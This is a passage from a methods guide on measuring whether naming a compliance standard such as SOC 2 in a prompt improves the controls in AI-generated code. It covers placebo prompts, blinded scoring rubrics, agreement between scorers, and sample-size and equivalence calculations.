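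Specificity alone can mislead. A context that left every SOC 2 control unchanged and made the other features 20 points worse would score +20. Specificity also looks too high if neutral code already has nearly all the other features, because R on that list then has little room to rise. The two lists should therefore have similar neutral scores, and a report should give both responses along with their difference.

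A stricter test is to name two standards with different requirements. For example, a clinic's payment page might take a card number and a referral letter. Naming PCI DSS should stop the program from keeping the card's security code, while naming HIPAA should make it record who opened the letter. If naming each standard mainly improves the controls that standard requires, the model is probably not just taking more care in general.

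Extra context can also make the code work less well. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) had models produce structured compliance documents from prompts with different amounts of regulatory guidance. With more guidance, the documents generally included more of the required content, but more of the output broke the technical format. For the upload handler, each condition needs a separate record of whether a user can still upload a file and get it back.

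### Holding the implied facts constant

The prompts can also state the facts that a regulatory label implies. Every condition, including the neutral one, could begin with "This handler runs in production for paying business customers and stores real documents." Naming SOC 2 then adds less new information. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) uses a similar remedy with models that simulate users. When changing one of a user's traits might shift choices about something else, the prompt states that the user has no preference there, and the researchers check whether those choices stay stable.

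Gui and Toubia warn that such detail reduces confounding but makes the simulation less realistic. That trade-off applies here too, because few developers describe their customers before asking for an upload handler. The extra description could also raise the neutral score, leaving less room for the SOC 2 sentence to improve it.

Which version to use depends on the question. A developer who wants to know what happens if they type "SOC 2" should use the short prompts, because the facts the term implies are part of its effect. A researcher who wants to know whether the model responds to the standard itself needs the prompts with a fixed background. If the SOC 2 effect were 38 points with the short prompts and 9 with the fixed background, the developer would use the first figure and the researcher the second.

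A researcher can also ask the model what it has assumed. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) asks simulated survey respondents for their region, income and religion as well as their answers to the question under study. For code, a researcher could give the model each prompt in a separate session and ask whether the service is in production, how many people use it and what data it holds. If the answers differ between the Project Heron sentence and the SOC 2 sentence, the two are not information equivalent. The sessions need to be separate because asking about sensitive data before the model writes the handler would give it a hint. The answers are only a guide, since a model may state one assumption and write code that fits another.

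Gui and Toubia also found that simulations became more accurate when the prompt explained the experiment and its random assignment of conditions. Such an explanation would defeat the purpose of a coding test, because a model that knew "SOC 2" had been picked at random would have a good reason to ignore it.

### When the task gives the answer away

The task text can already contain the requirement that the added context is meant to supply. Two of Dhuri's date-handling tasks mentioned time zones, one in a billing cutoff for a company working across US zones and the other in a nightly job that had to run correctly through clock changes. Dhuri's preamble required dates with explicit time zones, but all five models passed the date check on those two tasks with or without it. Dhuri presents this as an observation, since three of his other ten date tasks also mentioned time zones and he didn't analyse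 them separately.

An upload task can contain less obvious cues. In "Let users securely upload their private documents", the word "securely" makes security a requirement and "private" indicates that the data is sensitive. A filename such as patient_letters.py reveals the sector, and a supplied test called test_other_user_cannot_download reveals a control.

A prompt's wording can also suppress the model's response to regulatory context. Dhuri's tasks all end by asking for "complete, runnable code only", which suits automated scoring but discourages the model from listing what it left undone. An instruction to add nothing beyond the request could similarly discourage it from adding controls that the prompt didn't ask for.

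As a precaution, someone who hasn't seen the list of controls can write the tasks, and someone who has can check them for leaks. Researchers can also vary the leak by running the same conditions with "documents" and with "private documents". If SOC 2 adds 38 points to the first version and 12 to the second, researchers can infer little about its general effect from either version alone.

### The empty directory and the rest of the input

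An empty folder has no existing code to imitate, no project history and no instruction file. If the models in the Vanta study assumed their empty folder was a demonstration project, the neutral prompt was closer to "this is only a class exercise" than its wording suggests. Part of the gain from the SOC 2 sentence might then come from correcting that assumption, and the sentence might add less in a company's codebase.

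The Vanta researchers suggest two tests, neither of which they have run. In one, the agent works in a repository that already contains hardened code. In the other, the repository has an instruction file about compliance, but the request doesn't mention it. A fuller experiment would combine three choices:

- the context, which is either Project Heron or SOC 2;
- its location, which is the user message, the system message or a repository instruction file;
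- the existing code, which is absent, hardened or careless.

That gives 18 combinations. Adding a prompt with no context for each of the three kinds of repository brings the total to 21.

Each location needs its own placebo, because the location also gives the model information. An instruction file, for example, suggests that a team maintains the project, whatever the file contains. The researcher should therefore compare a file that mentions SOC 2 with an otherwise identical file that mentions Project Heron, and log whether the agent opened the file. The sentence should also stay in the same position within a message.

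The paired repositories of Sun and colleagues are a good model for the existing code. A hardened and a careless version of the clinic's repository should have the same framework and file names and about the same amount of code. Only the hardened version has an existing download route that checks who owns the file. Neither version should contain a comment about SOC 2, because that would put the declared context into the code.

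Suppose, again with invented scores, that replacing the placebo with the SOC 2 sentence raises the score from 82 to 90 in the hardened repository and from 25 to 60 in the careless one. The gain is larger in the careless repository, but the code is still much worse than what the model writes in the hardened repository without any mention of SOC 2. A team with those results would probably gain more from fixing its existing download routes than from rewording its prompts.

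The Vanta paper warns that an instruction loses influence as a session grows, and that an agent may drop it when condensing earlier text to save space. An experiment that asks for the handler in the first message can't measure either effect. Repeating the experiment with the request placed after ten unrelated tasks would help, provided the tasks are the same in every condition.

### Paraphrases

Any sentence that names a standard has features of wording unrelated to that standard. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) reviews evidence that paraphrasing an instruction or changing its format can alter how well a model performs. The Vanta study used one wording for each version of a task, and tests of other wordings are planned.

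The researcher should write several versions of each context before generating any code. For SOC 2, they might be "This service is subject to SOC 2", "SOC 2 applies to this code" and "Our SOC 2 audit covers this service". Suppose these gain 52, 45 and 17 points. The average is 38, but a study that used only the last version would have reported a much weaker effect. The researcher should also paraphrase the placebo, because a single unusually good or bad placebo sentence could create a difference by itself.

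A paraphrase must not add a new element, such as the threat in "We will lose our biggest client if this fails the SOC 2 audit." Deaconu and colleagues wrote two versions of their high-pressure prompt because their source allowed two readings, and they caution that words such as "must" and "urgent" may have effects of their own.

### Running the comparison

Even a well-designed set of prompts can give a false result if the runs differ in other ways.

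The text of the task should be identical across conditions, byte for byte, including spaces and line breaks. Dhuri published a checksum for each of his 100 prompts. Other people can use these short codes, which are computed from the files, to verify that the prompts haven't changed.

Each generation should run in a fresh session with no memory of the others. Otherwise, a model that has just seen the SOC 2 version of the prompt may carry its controls over to the neutral one. Vanta ran Claude Opus 5 in isolated sessions, but the session that coordinated them had access to the scoring lists. The researchers say the isolation reduced the risk of contamination but did not provably eliminate it.

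A provider can change a model or its default settings partway through an experiment. If all the neutral runs happen on Monday and all the SOC 2 runs on Thursday, the effect of such a change will look like an effect of the standard. Shuffling the full list of runs spreads that effect across the conditions. Dhuri instead made the two calls for each task one after the other, which keeps them close in time.

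A provider may send a request to a fallback model, so the name in the request doesn't establish which model answered. Dhuri stored the identifier that the provider returned with each output. Vanta had no confirmation in the response that Opus 5 had answered, and recommends that anyone repeating the study collect it.

Temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, should be the same in every condition. Dhuri requested zero throughout, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's services didn't accept that setting for the models he used, so those models ran at their defaults both with and without the preamble. This weakens comparisons between models, but each model's outputs with and without the preamble can still be compared.

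Identical settings can still affect the conditions differently. Dhuri's first output limit for Claude Sonnet 5 was too low. The model's reasoning used it up, and several answers to the longer prompt came back empty. He raised the limit and retried them. Later he found that 16 of his 500 saved outputs were cut off, 14 of them from prompts with the preamble. Most of his checkers couldn't read the broken files and so reported no defects in them, which made the preamble look better. His conclusions held when he removed the affected pairs, but those of a study with a smaller effect might not have.

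### Fixing predictions and scoring in advance

After reading a few hundred handlers, a researcher can almost always find some control that SOC 2 seems to have improved. *Pre-registration* guards against this. The researcher publishes or deposits a dated record of the predictions, scoring method and planned analysis before generating any code.

For the upload handler, the researcher might predict that the SOC 2 prompt will score at least 15 points higher than the Project Heron prompt on SOC 2 controls, and that the ISO 216 prompt will score within 5 points of Project Heron. The researcher should also record what would count against the claim. For example, if the ISO 216 prompt produces more than half of the SOC 2 gain, the researcher will attribute most of the effect to official wording.

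Dhuri registered his study on 18 August 2026, made four dated additions to the plan, and generated the code on 5 and 6 September. He committed in advance to reporting three kinds of unfavourable result first, and he ruled out regenerating any successful output, so he couldn't keep trying until he got a better one. Vanta also registered predictions, some of which were wrong. It predicted that neutral code for the database task would satisfy 40–60% of the controls, but the code from each of the first two models satisfied 77%.

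Researchers can legitimately fix an inadequate plan if readers can see what changed. Nothing in the first 16 programs matched Vanta's original list of insecure acts. The researchers added five types of flaw to the list, rescored the same files and found three real vulnerabilities. They reported that they had chosen the new list after seeing the code. İşcan goes further and treats anything he notices during exploration as a new hypothesis, which he claims only if it holds up on freshly generated code.

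Dhuri pre-registered a detailed plan and documented his departures from it, but the plan had no placebo preamble, which left open whether the preamble's length affected the results. He also wrote the preamble, the tasks and the checkers himself, which could have biased the results. Another researcher could reduce that risk by asking outsiders to write the tasks and by hiding from the scorers which prompt produced each handler.

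## How can one tell whether the code meets the requirement better?

To score an upload handler against SOC 2, a researcher has to turn the standard's broad criteria into yes-or-no questions about the program. Each question is called an *item*, and the set of items is a *rubric*. The researcher then needs a way to answer each question, such as a text search, a human reviewer or a test that runs the program.

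### From a criterion to a test

SOC 2's criterion CC6.3 asks a company to manage access by role and to give people only the access they need. A researcher could get from there to a test of the upload handler in these steps:

| Step | Result | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Access follows roles and least privilege | Whether the criterion applies to this handler |
| Reading for this handler | Users may open only their own documents | Whether support staff also need access |
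| Technical artefact | The download route compares the document's owner with the logged-in user before sending the file | Whether to accept an alternative, such as a private link that expires |
| Yes-or-no item | Does every route that returns a stored file refuse users who don't own it? | Whether a preview image counts as the file |
| Test | Ana uploads a letter. Ben logs in and requests it, and the handler refuses. Ana requests it and gets it back. | Which routes and users to try |

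The test includes Ana's download because a handler that refused everyone would otherwise pass.

Even a good rubric involves decisions like those in the right-hand column. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) states that applying the criteria requires judgment. Many of the criteria include the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", and in a SOC 2 audit those objectives depend on what the company has promised its customers. AICPA also lists "points of focus" for each criterion but doesn't require an assessment of every point, so a rubric that made them all compulsory would be stricter than the standard.

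A rubric should also state which version of the criteria it uses. After AICPA revised its guidance in 2022, EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned that companies might need to change their controls to comply.

Mappings of the criteria to specific controls can differ widely. AICPA's mapping to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, contains 385 criterion-control pairs. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* includes only 135 of those pairs. Open Security Architecture had AI models rate each criterion three times and kept the controls that appeared in at least two ratings. AICPA set out to list every related control, which explains part of the gap, but rubrics built from the two mappings would still differ a great deal.

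*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* used four rubrics of 12 to 15 items and published the criterion behind each item, so that readers who disagree can rescore the same code. CC6.1, the criterion on logical access, led to items as different as default encryption, key rotation and password hashing. The rubrics left out criteria that a single file can't satisfy. The paper scored the upload task under confidentiality, although the task involves personal data, because SOC 2's privacy criteria mostly concern notice, consent and people's rights over their data.

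An item can also lose part of the rule it came from. In an example from *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026), a language model classified a company as compliant with a data-protection rule because the company had publicly disclosed its outsourcing arrangements, but the model missed the rule's timing conditions. The item "Does the handler delete documents?" similarly omits timing, so a deletion function that nothing calls would pass. "Does the handler delete each document within 90 days of upload?" includes the timing, and a tester can check it by moving the program's clock forward.

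The rubric needs a rule for scoring items that don't apply. In the Vanta study, Claude Opus 5's login service set no cookies, so the item about secure cookie settings did not apply. The study's original convention counts the item as a failure, which gives the service 12.5 out of 14, or 89%. Counting it as satisfied gives 96%. The half point also means that at least one item meant to be yes-or-no received partial credit.

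Another choice is whether to score the file or the system it creates. Amazon's storage service has encrypted new storage areas by default since January 2023, so data is encrypted even if the program doesn't turn encryption on. Crediting that default and a similar one for blocking public access raises the score of the two older models' neutral storage programs from 7 to 9 out of 15.

The AICPA distinguishes a type 1 SOC 2 report, which covers whether a company has designed suitable controls, from a type 2 report, which also tests whether those controls worked over a period. Source code can contribute evidence about design, but it can't show that a control, such as an access check, was running during that period.

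### Missing controls and dangerous code

Suppose two handlers each satisfy ten of twelve items. One has no retention rule and no malware scan. The other has both, but anyone can download any document, and an error page lets visitors run code on the server. Both would get the same combined score. The Vanta researchers decided in advance to treat insecure constructions as more serious than omissions and to count them separately, so that extra logging couldn't offset an open download route.

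Both counts are needed. An empty file contains no insecure constructions, but it omits every control. Adding a control can also create a new weakness. For example, an access log that records every user's email address meets the logging requirement but leaks personal data.

The number of insecure constructions found also depends on how many kinds the researcher looks for. Vanta's original list had four: publicly accessible storage, weak password storage, credentials written into the code, and personal data in logs. Its automatic scorer raised ten flags across the first 16 programs, all false alarms. The researchers suspected that the list was too narrow and added five categories from the prohibitions that Vanta generates from an organisation's SOC 2 controls: exposed debugging tools, missing ownership checks, injection attacks, unsafe loading of stored data, and download paths that reach outside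 the intended folder.

The three flaws that the longer list revealed in the unchanged files were all in upload handlers from neutral prompts:

- Claude Fable 5's handler exposed a debugging console through which a visitor could run code on the server.
- The same handler let anyone download any document.
- Claude Opus 4.8's handler had an open download route too, and another route returned every user's name and email address.

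The paper's summary refers to flaws in three programs, but the locations it lists show that the first two flaws are in the same file. The three flaws found with the longer list were therefore in two of the eight neutral programs. A study should report both the number of flaws and the number of programs containing them, since one carelessly written program can contain several flaws.

The original result of zero meant only that the code contained none of the four listed problems, and Vanta now treats all its counts as lower bounds. Totals from studies with different lists aren't comparable. Within one study, if researchers choose the list after reading the neutral code, it may favour the flaws that occurred there. The later tests of Opus 5 avoid that problem because the researchers fixed the longer list before generating the code. The upload handlers Opus 5 wrote had neither the debugging console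 nor the open download route.

### Text, length and comments

It is easy to measure how much a program's text changes when the prompt mentions SOC 2, but we learn little about the controls that way. An ownership check may take one line, while renaming variables can change dozens of lines without affecting behaviour. Two handlers generated from the same neutral prompt will also usually differ.

Length has similar problems. One program in the Vanta study included a folder of third-party libraries, which made it much longer and triggered four flags for code the model hadn't written.

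Comments and README files don't change what the program does, so they shouldn't count as working controls. They can also trigger false alarms. For example, Vanta's automatic scorer flagged a README for describing open network access, although the README was explaining that the configuration rejects it. Researchers who care about documentation can score it separately.

### Comparing the instruments

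| Instrument | How it checks the handler | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Searches the text for strings such as "encrypt" | Reads comments as code; can't work out computed values |
| Syntax-tree checker | Parses the code and looks for structures, such as a call to a weak hash function | Misses problems that depend on other files or on values set while the program runs |
| Security scanner | Applies ready-made rules for known weaknesses | Misses absent access checks; flags code that the task requires |
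| Formal verification | Searches mathematically for an input that triggers a defined fault | Covers only faults that someone has expressed as a formula |
| Model grader | A language model reads the code and answers each item | May be lenient or inconsistent; comments may influence it |
| Human review | A person reads the code and answers each item | Takes time; reviewers disagree |
| Execution | Sends real requests to the program, including attacks | Covers only what the tests try |

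The categories overlap, since some scanners also parse the code into a syntax tree.

Pattern matching often fails on well-designed code. Vanta's scorer rejected a database configuration because its backup period came from a variable, although the default was 30 days and the configuration refused anything under 7 days. It also failed upload handlers that stored files under random names, because they didn't call the usual function for cleaning file names. They didn't need to, since the user's file name had no effect on where the file was stored.

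The nine checkers that Dhuri used work on the syntax tree, which leaves out comments, so they give no credit for compliance language. But such a checker may report no defects in a file it can't parse, as his cut-off outputs showed.

Widely used security scanners can miss most insecure programs and flag many secure ones. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, compared the scanners Semgrep and Bandit with independent measures of security. On one set of 140 Python tasks, 62.0–87.3% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model. The scanners flagged only 4.2–5.6% of those insecure programs. They caught 80.0–93.8% of the insecure programs on another set, whose creators chose the tasks because scanners flag typical solutions to them. However, a model grader judged 39–52% of the working programs flagged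 on that set to be secure.

Lunghi and colleagues also used scanner alerts to guide models in writing or revising code. On the second set of tasks, they tried four methods with each of three models. The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that worked and were secure according to the independent grader rose significantly in only two. Telling a model "We scan this code with Semgrep" could have a similar effect, so a researcher testing that prompt shouldn't use Semgrep as the only measure of security. The study covered three open-weight models, short Python programs and the scanners' standard rules, so other tools or tuned rules might do better.

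Formal verification can provide much stronger evidence about a narrow fault. Suppose a C program reserves memory for n numbers of four bytes each and calculates the size in 32-bit arithmetic, where results wrap around at 2³². If n = 2³⁰ + 1, then 4n = 2³² + 4, which wraps to 4. The program reserves four bytes and then tries to store more than a billion numbers. A solver can find that value of n automatically, and Blain and Noiseux used one to prove the existence of flaws that common scanners mostly missed. To check owner-only downloads this way, someone would first have to express the rule about owners as a formula.

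Model graders and human reviewers can follow what a program is meant to do, but their labels depend on what they count as secure enough. When Lunghi and colleagues had two experienced software engineers label the same 50 programs, the engineers agreed on only 33. One labeled 30 programs secure and the other 17. The model grader's labels matched the first engineer's on 74% of the programs and the second's on 72%. Its labels were therefore about as defensible as a person's, but this agreement doesn't establish that they were correct, because the engineers often disagreed with each other.

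Legal requirements cause similar disagreements. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), legal experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely 120 fictional AI systems were to comply with articles of the EU AI Act. They read excerpts of technical documentation, not code. Their agreement was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement), and three experts rated one credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5.

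Some models came close to the experts' median. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of it on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The older o3 mini was much more lenient, rating 54.2% of excerpts above the median and 1.7% below it. Asking GPT-4o for "harsh" and "critical" answers made it less lenient but worsened its results on the study's other measures of agreement. A model grader therefore needs to be compared with human raters on the kind of material it will score, even if its prompt asks it to be strict.

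A tester can check some controls directly by running the program, for example by trying to download Ana's letter as Ben. Others, such as encryption, are harder to observe. An upload followed by a download looks the same whether or not the handler encrypts the stored file, so the tester has to inspect the bytes on the disk. Vanta didn't run the generated code when scoring it, so its scores are evidence of what the code contains but don't show that the controls work.

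### How well three scorers agreed

The Vanta researchers tested their scoring on the first 16 programs, which two models wrote for four tasks under two prompts. The four rubrics contained 54 items in total, which gave 54 × 4 = 216 judgments. The pattern scorer passed 157 of the 216, a blinded model grader passed 172, and the human review passed 169.

The pattern scorer and model grader agreed on 189 judgments, or 87.5%:

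| | Model grader: pass | Model grader: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern scorer: pass | 151 | 6 |
| Pattern scorer: fail | 21 | 38 |

The pattern scorer gave the lower score in 21 of the 27 disagreements.

Because most items passed, two scorers would often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the probability that both scorers would pass an item or both would fail it if each kept its overall pass rate but scored independently. In this case, it is (157/216 × 172/216) + (59/216 × 44/216) = 0.634. Kappa is (0.875 − 0.634) / (1 − 0.634) = 0.658. The two engineers who labelled programs for Lunghi and colleagues had a lower kappa, 0.361, but they were judging the broader question of whether each program was secure.

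The human total isn't a fully independent standard. Vanta's reviewers checked every item that the pattern scorer failed, but they checked its passes only when the model grader disagreed. They therefore had many more chances to raise the pattern scorer's total than to lower it. This may partly explain why the pattern scorer gave no program a higher score than the human review did.

Scoring errors also affect estimates of responsiveness. Let p be the true share of items that the code satisfies, a the chance that the instrument passes a satisfied item, and b the chance that it passes an unsatisfied one. The expected score is

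ap + b(1 − p).

Suppose a = 0.9, b = 0.1, and the SOC 2 prompt raises the true share from 40% to 80%. The measured scores are then 42% and 74%, a gain of 32 points when the real gain is 40. If the SOC 2 prompt also leads the model to put more settings in variables, a pattern scorer may detect fewer of them. With a = 0.8 for that prompt alone, its measured score falls to 66% and the measured gain to 24 points.

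### A computed value that passed

The pattern scorer also passed unsafe code. One of Vanta's tasks was to write a database configuration in Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files. The setting skip_final_snapshot controls whether Amazon's database service skips the final backup when a database is deleted. The scorer looked for a line that set it directly to true.

Opus 5's neutral configuration set it through a chain of values:

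1. skip_final_snapshot takes its value from a local variable of the same name.
2. That variable is true whenever the environment is not production.
3. The environment is "dev" unless the user changes it.

With the default settings, the result is true, and deleting the database destroys its data without a final backup. The words "skip_final_snapshot = true" never appear in the file, so the scorer passed it. Reviewers found the problem because they rechecked passed items for Opus 5, which they hadn't done systematically for the two earlier models.

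Whether this is a flaw depends on the use. The model documented the behaviour, production databases keep their final backup, and a team that creates and deletes test databases every day may want it this way. The danger is that a team could store real data without changing the default. A better test would generate Terraform's *plan*, which can show the values Terraform will use, once with the environment set to "dev" and once with it set to production. The rubric would state which results are acceptable in each environment.

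### A blinded scoring procedure

A grader who knows that a handler came from the SOC 2 prompt may expect better code and give it the benefit of the doubt. This procedure reduces that risk:

1. Before generating code, fix the rubric and the list of insecure constructions. Give each item its criterion, its test, the alternatives it accepts and a policy for when it doesn't apply.
2. Put each program in a folder with a random name, and keep the record of which prompt produced it away from the graders. Vanta's model grader received code this way, without model names, prompt labels or earlier scores.
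3. Remove comments and README files from the grading copies, since a note such as "required for SOC 2" reveals the prompt. Score the documentation separately.
4. Run the original program and test its basic function, which for the handler means an upload followed by a download.
5. Test controls by running the program where possible. Request Ana's letter as Ben, move the clock forward 90 days, and inspect the stored bytes.
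6. For the remaining items, have two graders work independently. A person settles their disagreements and also rechecks a random sample of the items on which they agreed, including passes.
7. Ask the graders to guess which prompt produced each program and why. Correct guesses based on better access checks are unavoidable, but correct guesses based on leftover wording mean that step 3 failed.
8. Match the scores to the prompts only after every score is final.

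The main result should require the program both to work and to satisfy the control, because code can become more secure simply because it stops working. In one of the benchmarks that Lunghi and colleagues used, the server had to accept connections from outside its container, but a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. When alerts guided the models, they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that suffered a successful attack fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but many were harder to attack only because nobody could reach them. The share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

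For a full rubric, a simple joint score is

Y = F × C,

where F is 1 if the program passes its functional tests and 0 otherwise, and C is its conformance. Broken programs stay in the average with a score of zero. A researcher should also report F, C and the number of insecure constructions separately, so that readers can see why Y changed.

The invented results below show the same idea for the owner-only download, with 100 handlers from each prompt.

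| Prompt | Working | Owner-only check present | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 96 | 50 | 48 |
| SOC 2 named | 80 | 84 | 66 |

Scoring only the access check would suggest that the SOC 2 sentence produces 34 more good handlers per hundred, but only 18 more both work and keep Ben out of Ana's documents.

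## How many generations are needed, and when does no difference mean no effect?

If naming SOC 2 raises the number of working handlers with owner-only downloads from 48 to 66 out of 100, the observed gain is 18 points, but another 200 handlers would give a somewhat different figure. The *standard error*, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is

√(0.48 × 0.52/100 + 0.66 × 0.34/100) ≈ 0.069,

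or 6.9 points. A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, in this case from 4.5 to 31.5 points. Two hundred handlers are therefore enough to conclude that the sentence helps on this task, but not whether it helps a little or a lot.

### Variation between runs of the same prompt

Vanta's researchers had far less evidence because they generated only one program for each combination of model, task and prompt. On their longest rubric, which had 15 items, a single item was worth 6.7 points.

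Suppose that nine of the 15 items come out the same way every time, and that each of the other six appears independently in half of the programs. The scores of two programs from the same prompt would then differ by at least two items, or 13.3 points, 39% of the time. If each score comes from a single program, a gap of that size between two models, or between a neutral prompt and a SOC 2 prompt, is weak evidence that either is better.

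Agents can vary even more than that. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios. It passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so the average can be stable even when results on individual tasks vary widely.

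In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each configuration ten times on 500 software repair tasks. The best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one pair of runs, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. It then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other, opened the code differently, and fixed the bug only in the second. With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation of a run's score would be about 3.2 (√10) times as large.

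Both of those runs used temperature zero, so that setting doesn't remove the problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. A model that writes an access check in 60% of handlers at its normal temperature may write one in nearly all of them at zero, and the researcher would then be studying different behaviour from what users get.

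A researcher can see the noise directly by comparing the neutral prompt with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a *null test*. Two independent samples from the same model should show no difference, so any gap between them indicates how much apparent change is chance. For the upload handler, a researcher would generate two neutral batches, score both blind, and be wary of any SOC 2 effect no larger than the gap between them.

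### Comparing the conditions task by task

Some tasks are harder than others, and that variation can hide the effect of a prompt. A *paired comparison* removes much of it by subtracting the neutral score from the SOC 2 score on each task and analysing the differences. With A and B as the scores under the two prompts,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

When the same tasks tend to be hard under both prompts, the covariance is positive and pairing gives a smaller standard error without requiring more generations. Pairing can't remove the randomness of generation itself. It doesn't help on a single task, because the first neutral handler is no more related to the first SOC 2 handler than to any other SOC 2 handler.

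The simplest paired analysis is the *sign test*, which uses only the direction of each difference. Dhuri gave GPT-5.6 Sol 50 tasks with and without his preamble of stated rules. His checkers found the same number of defects in 40 pairs, which the test discards. Of the ten pairs that differed, nine had fewer defects with the preamble. If the preamble had no effect, each of the ten would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the chance of nine or ten going the same way as these would be

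(10 + 1)/2¹⁰ = 11/1024 ≈ 0.0107.

Doubling that probability to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives the *p-value*, about 0.021. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

This result is fragile, because the p-value would have been 0.11 if eight of the ten pairs had improved instead of nine. Dhuri generated each program once, so a second run might well have changed one or two pairs. The results for his other four models are much more robust, because 17 to 26 pairs differed for each model and no more than two got worse with the preamble.

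The sign test also needs at least six differing pairs to reach significance at the 0.05 level, however large the prompt's effect. With five pairs that all improve, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625.

### How many generations will detect an improvement

A researcher should choose the number of generations before starting, based on the smallest improvement worth finding. The usual targets are a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction when there is no effect, and an 80% chance, called the study's *power*, of detecting an improvement of that size if it is real.

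Suppose half of the neutral handlers include an access check and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 60%. The number of independent generations for each prompt, or *arm*, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] / 0.10² ≈ 385.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 80% targets. The square brackets hold the variances of the two arms, and the denominator is the squared improvement. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 per arm, or 780 in total, is a reasonable plan.

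With 50 generations per arm, the same study would detect that rise only about 17% of the time. If it found nothing, the most likely explanation might be that the sample was too small. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the sample needed. Dhuri cites a four-point effect that Blain and Noiseux measured for a general request for security. Near a 50% baseline, detecting an effect of that size would take about 2,450 generations per arm.

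### Showing that an effect is close to zero

Suppose the 50-per-arm study finds access checks in 25 neutral handlers and 28 SOC 2 handlers. The 6-point difference isn't significant, but we can't conclude that naming SOC 2 has no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +26 points, so the data are compatible with a substantial improvement and with some harm.

*Equivalence testing* assumes that the true difference is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first chooses a margin, such as ±10 points, within which a difference would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a drop of 10 points or more and a rise of 10 points or more. With a 5% error rate for each test, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

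If the true difference is zero and half the handlers in each arm include the control, 80% power requires

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [0.25 + 0.25] / 0.10² ≈ 428,

or about 430 per arm. The 1.645 is the one-sided 5% value. The 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failure at each edge of the margin, which adds up to the 20% that 80% power permits. With 430 per arm the interval extends 5.6 points either way, so the observed difference must be smaller than 4.4 points to pass.

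| Aim, when half of neutral handlers have the control | Generations per arm (rounded up) |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise to 90% | 20 |
| Detect a rise to 70% | 95 |
| Detect a rise to 60% | 390 |
| Detect a rise to 55% | 1,570 |
| Show that a true difference of zero lies within ±10 points | 430 |
| Show that a true difference of zero lies within ±5 points | 1,720 |

A difference can also be significant and still fall within the margin. With 2,000 handlers per arm, rates of 50% and 54% differ by 4 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points. The sentence has an effect, but it is smaller than the researcher said would matter.

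The margin therefore needs a justification, and the researcher should set it before generating any code, as Kaplan did. Ten points may be too wide for the SOC 2 sentence. Adding the sentence takes a developer a few seconds, and a 5-point rise would give one more handler in twenty an access check. Someone testing a long compliance document that slows every request could defend a wider margin.

An equivalence result also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved indistinguishably from a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A researcher who finds that the SOC 2 sentence has no effect at one reasoning setting should test another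 before claiming that the model ignores it.

### Why repeats are not extra tasks

The figures above assume independent generations. Repeated handlers for one upload task can count as independent if the conclusion is only about that task. They don't count as independent for a conclusion about backend tasks in general, because ten results from the same task share its peculiarities. If the task has a ceiling, for example, all ten paired differences will be near zero.

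Let m be the number of pairs generated for each task and ρ the correlation between paired differences from the same task. The shared part of those differences inflates the variance of the average by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 tasks, ten pairs for each and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 500 pairs carry as much information as 500/5.5 ≈ 91 independent ones. Treating all 500 as independent would make the confidence interval less than half its proper width. In real data from a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

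Generating more pairs per task soon adds little information. With 50 tasks and the same correlation, one pair per task is equivalent to 50 independent pairs, two to 67, ten to 91, and infinitely many to only 100. One pair for each of 100 different tasks would therefore be as informative as infinitely many pairs for each of 50.

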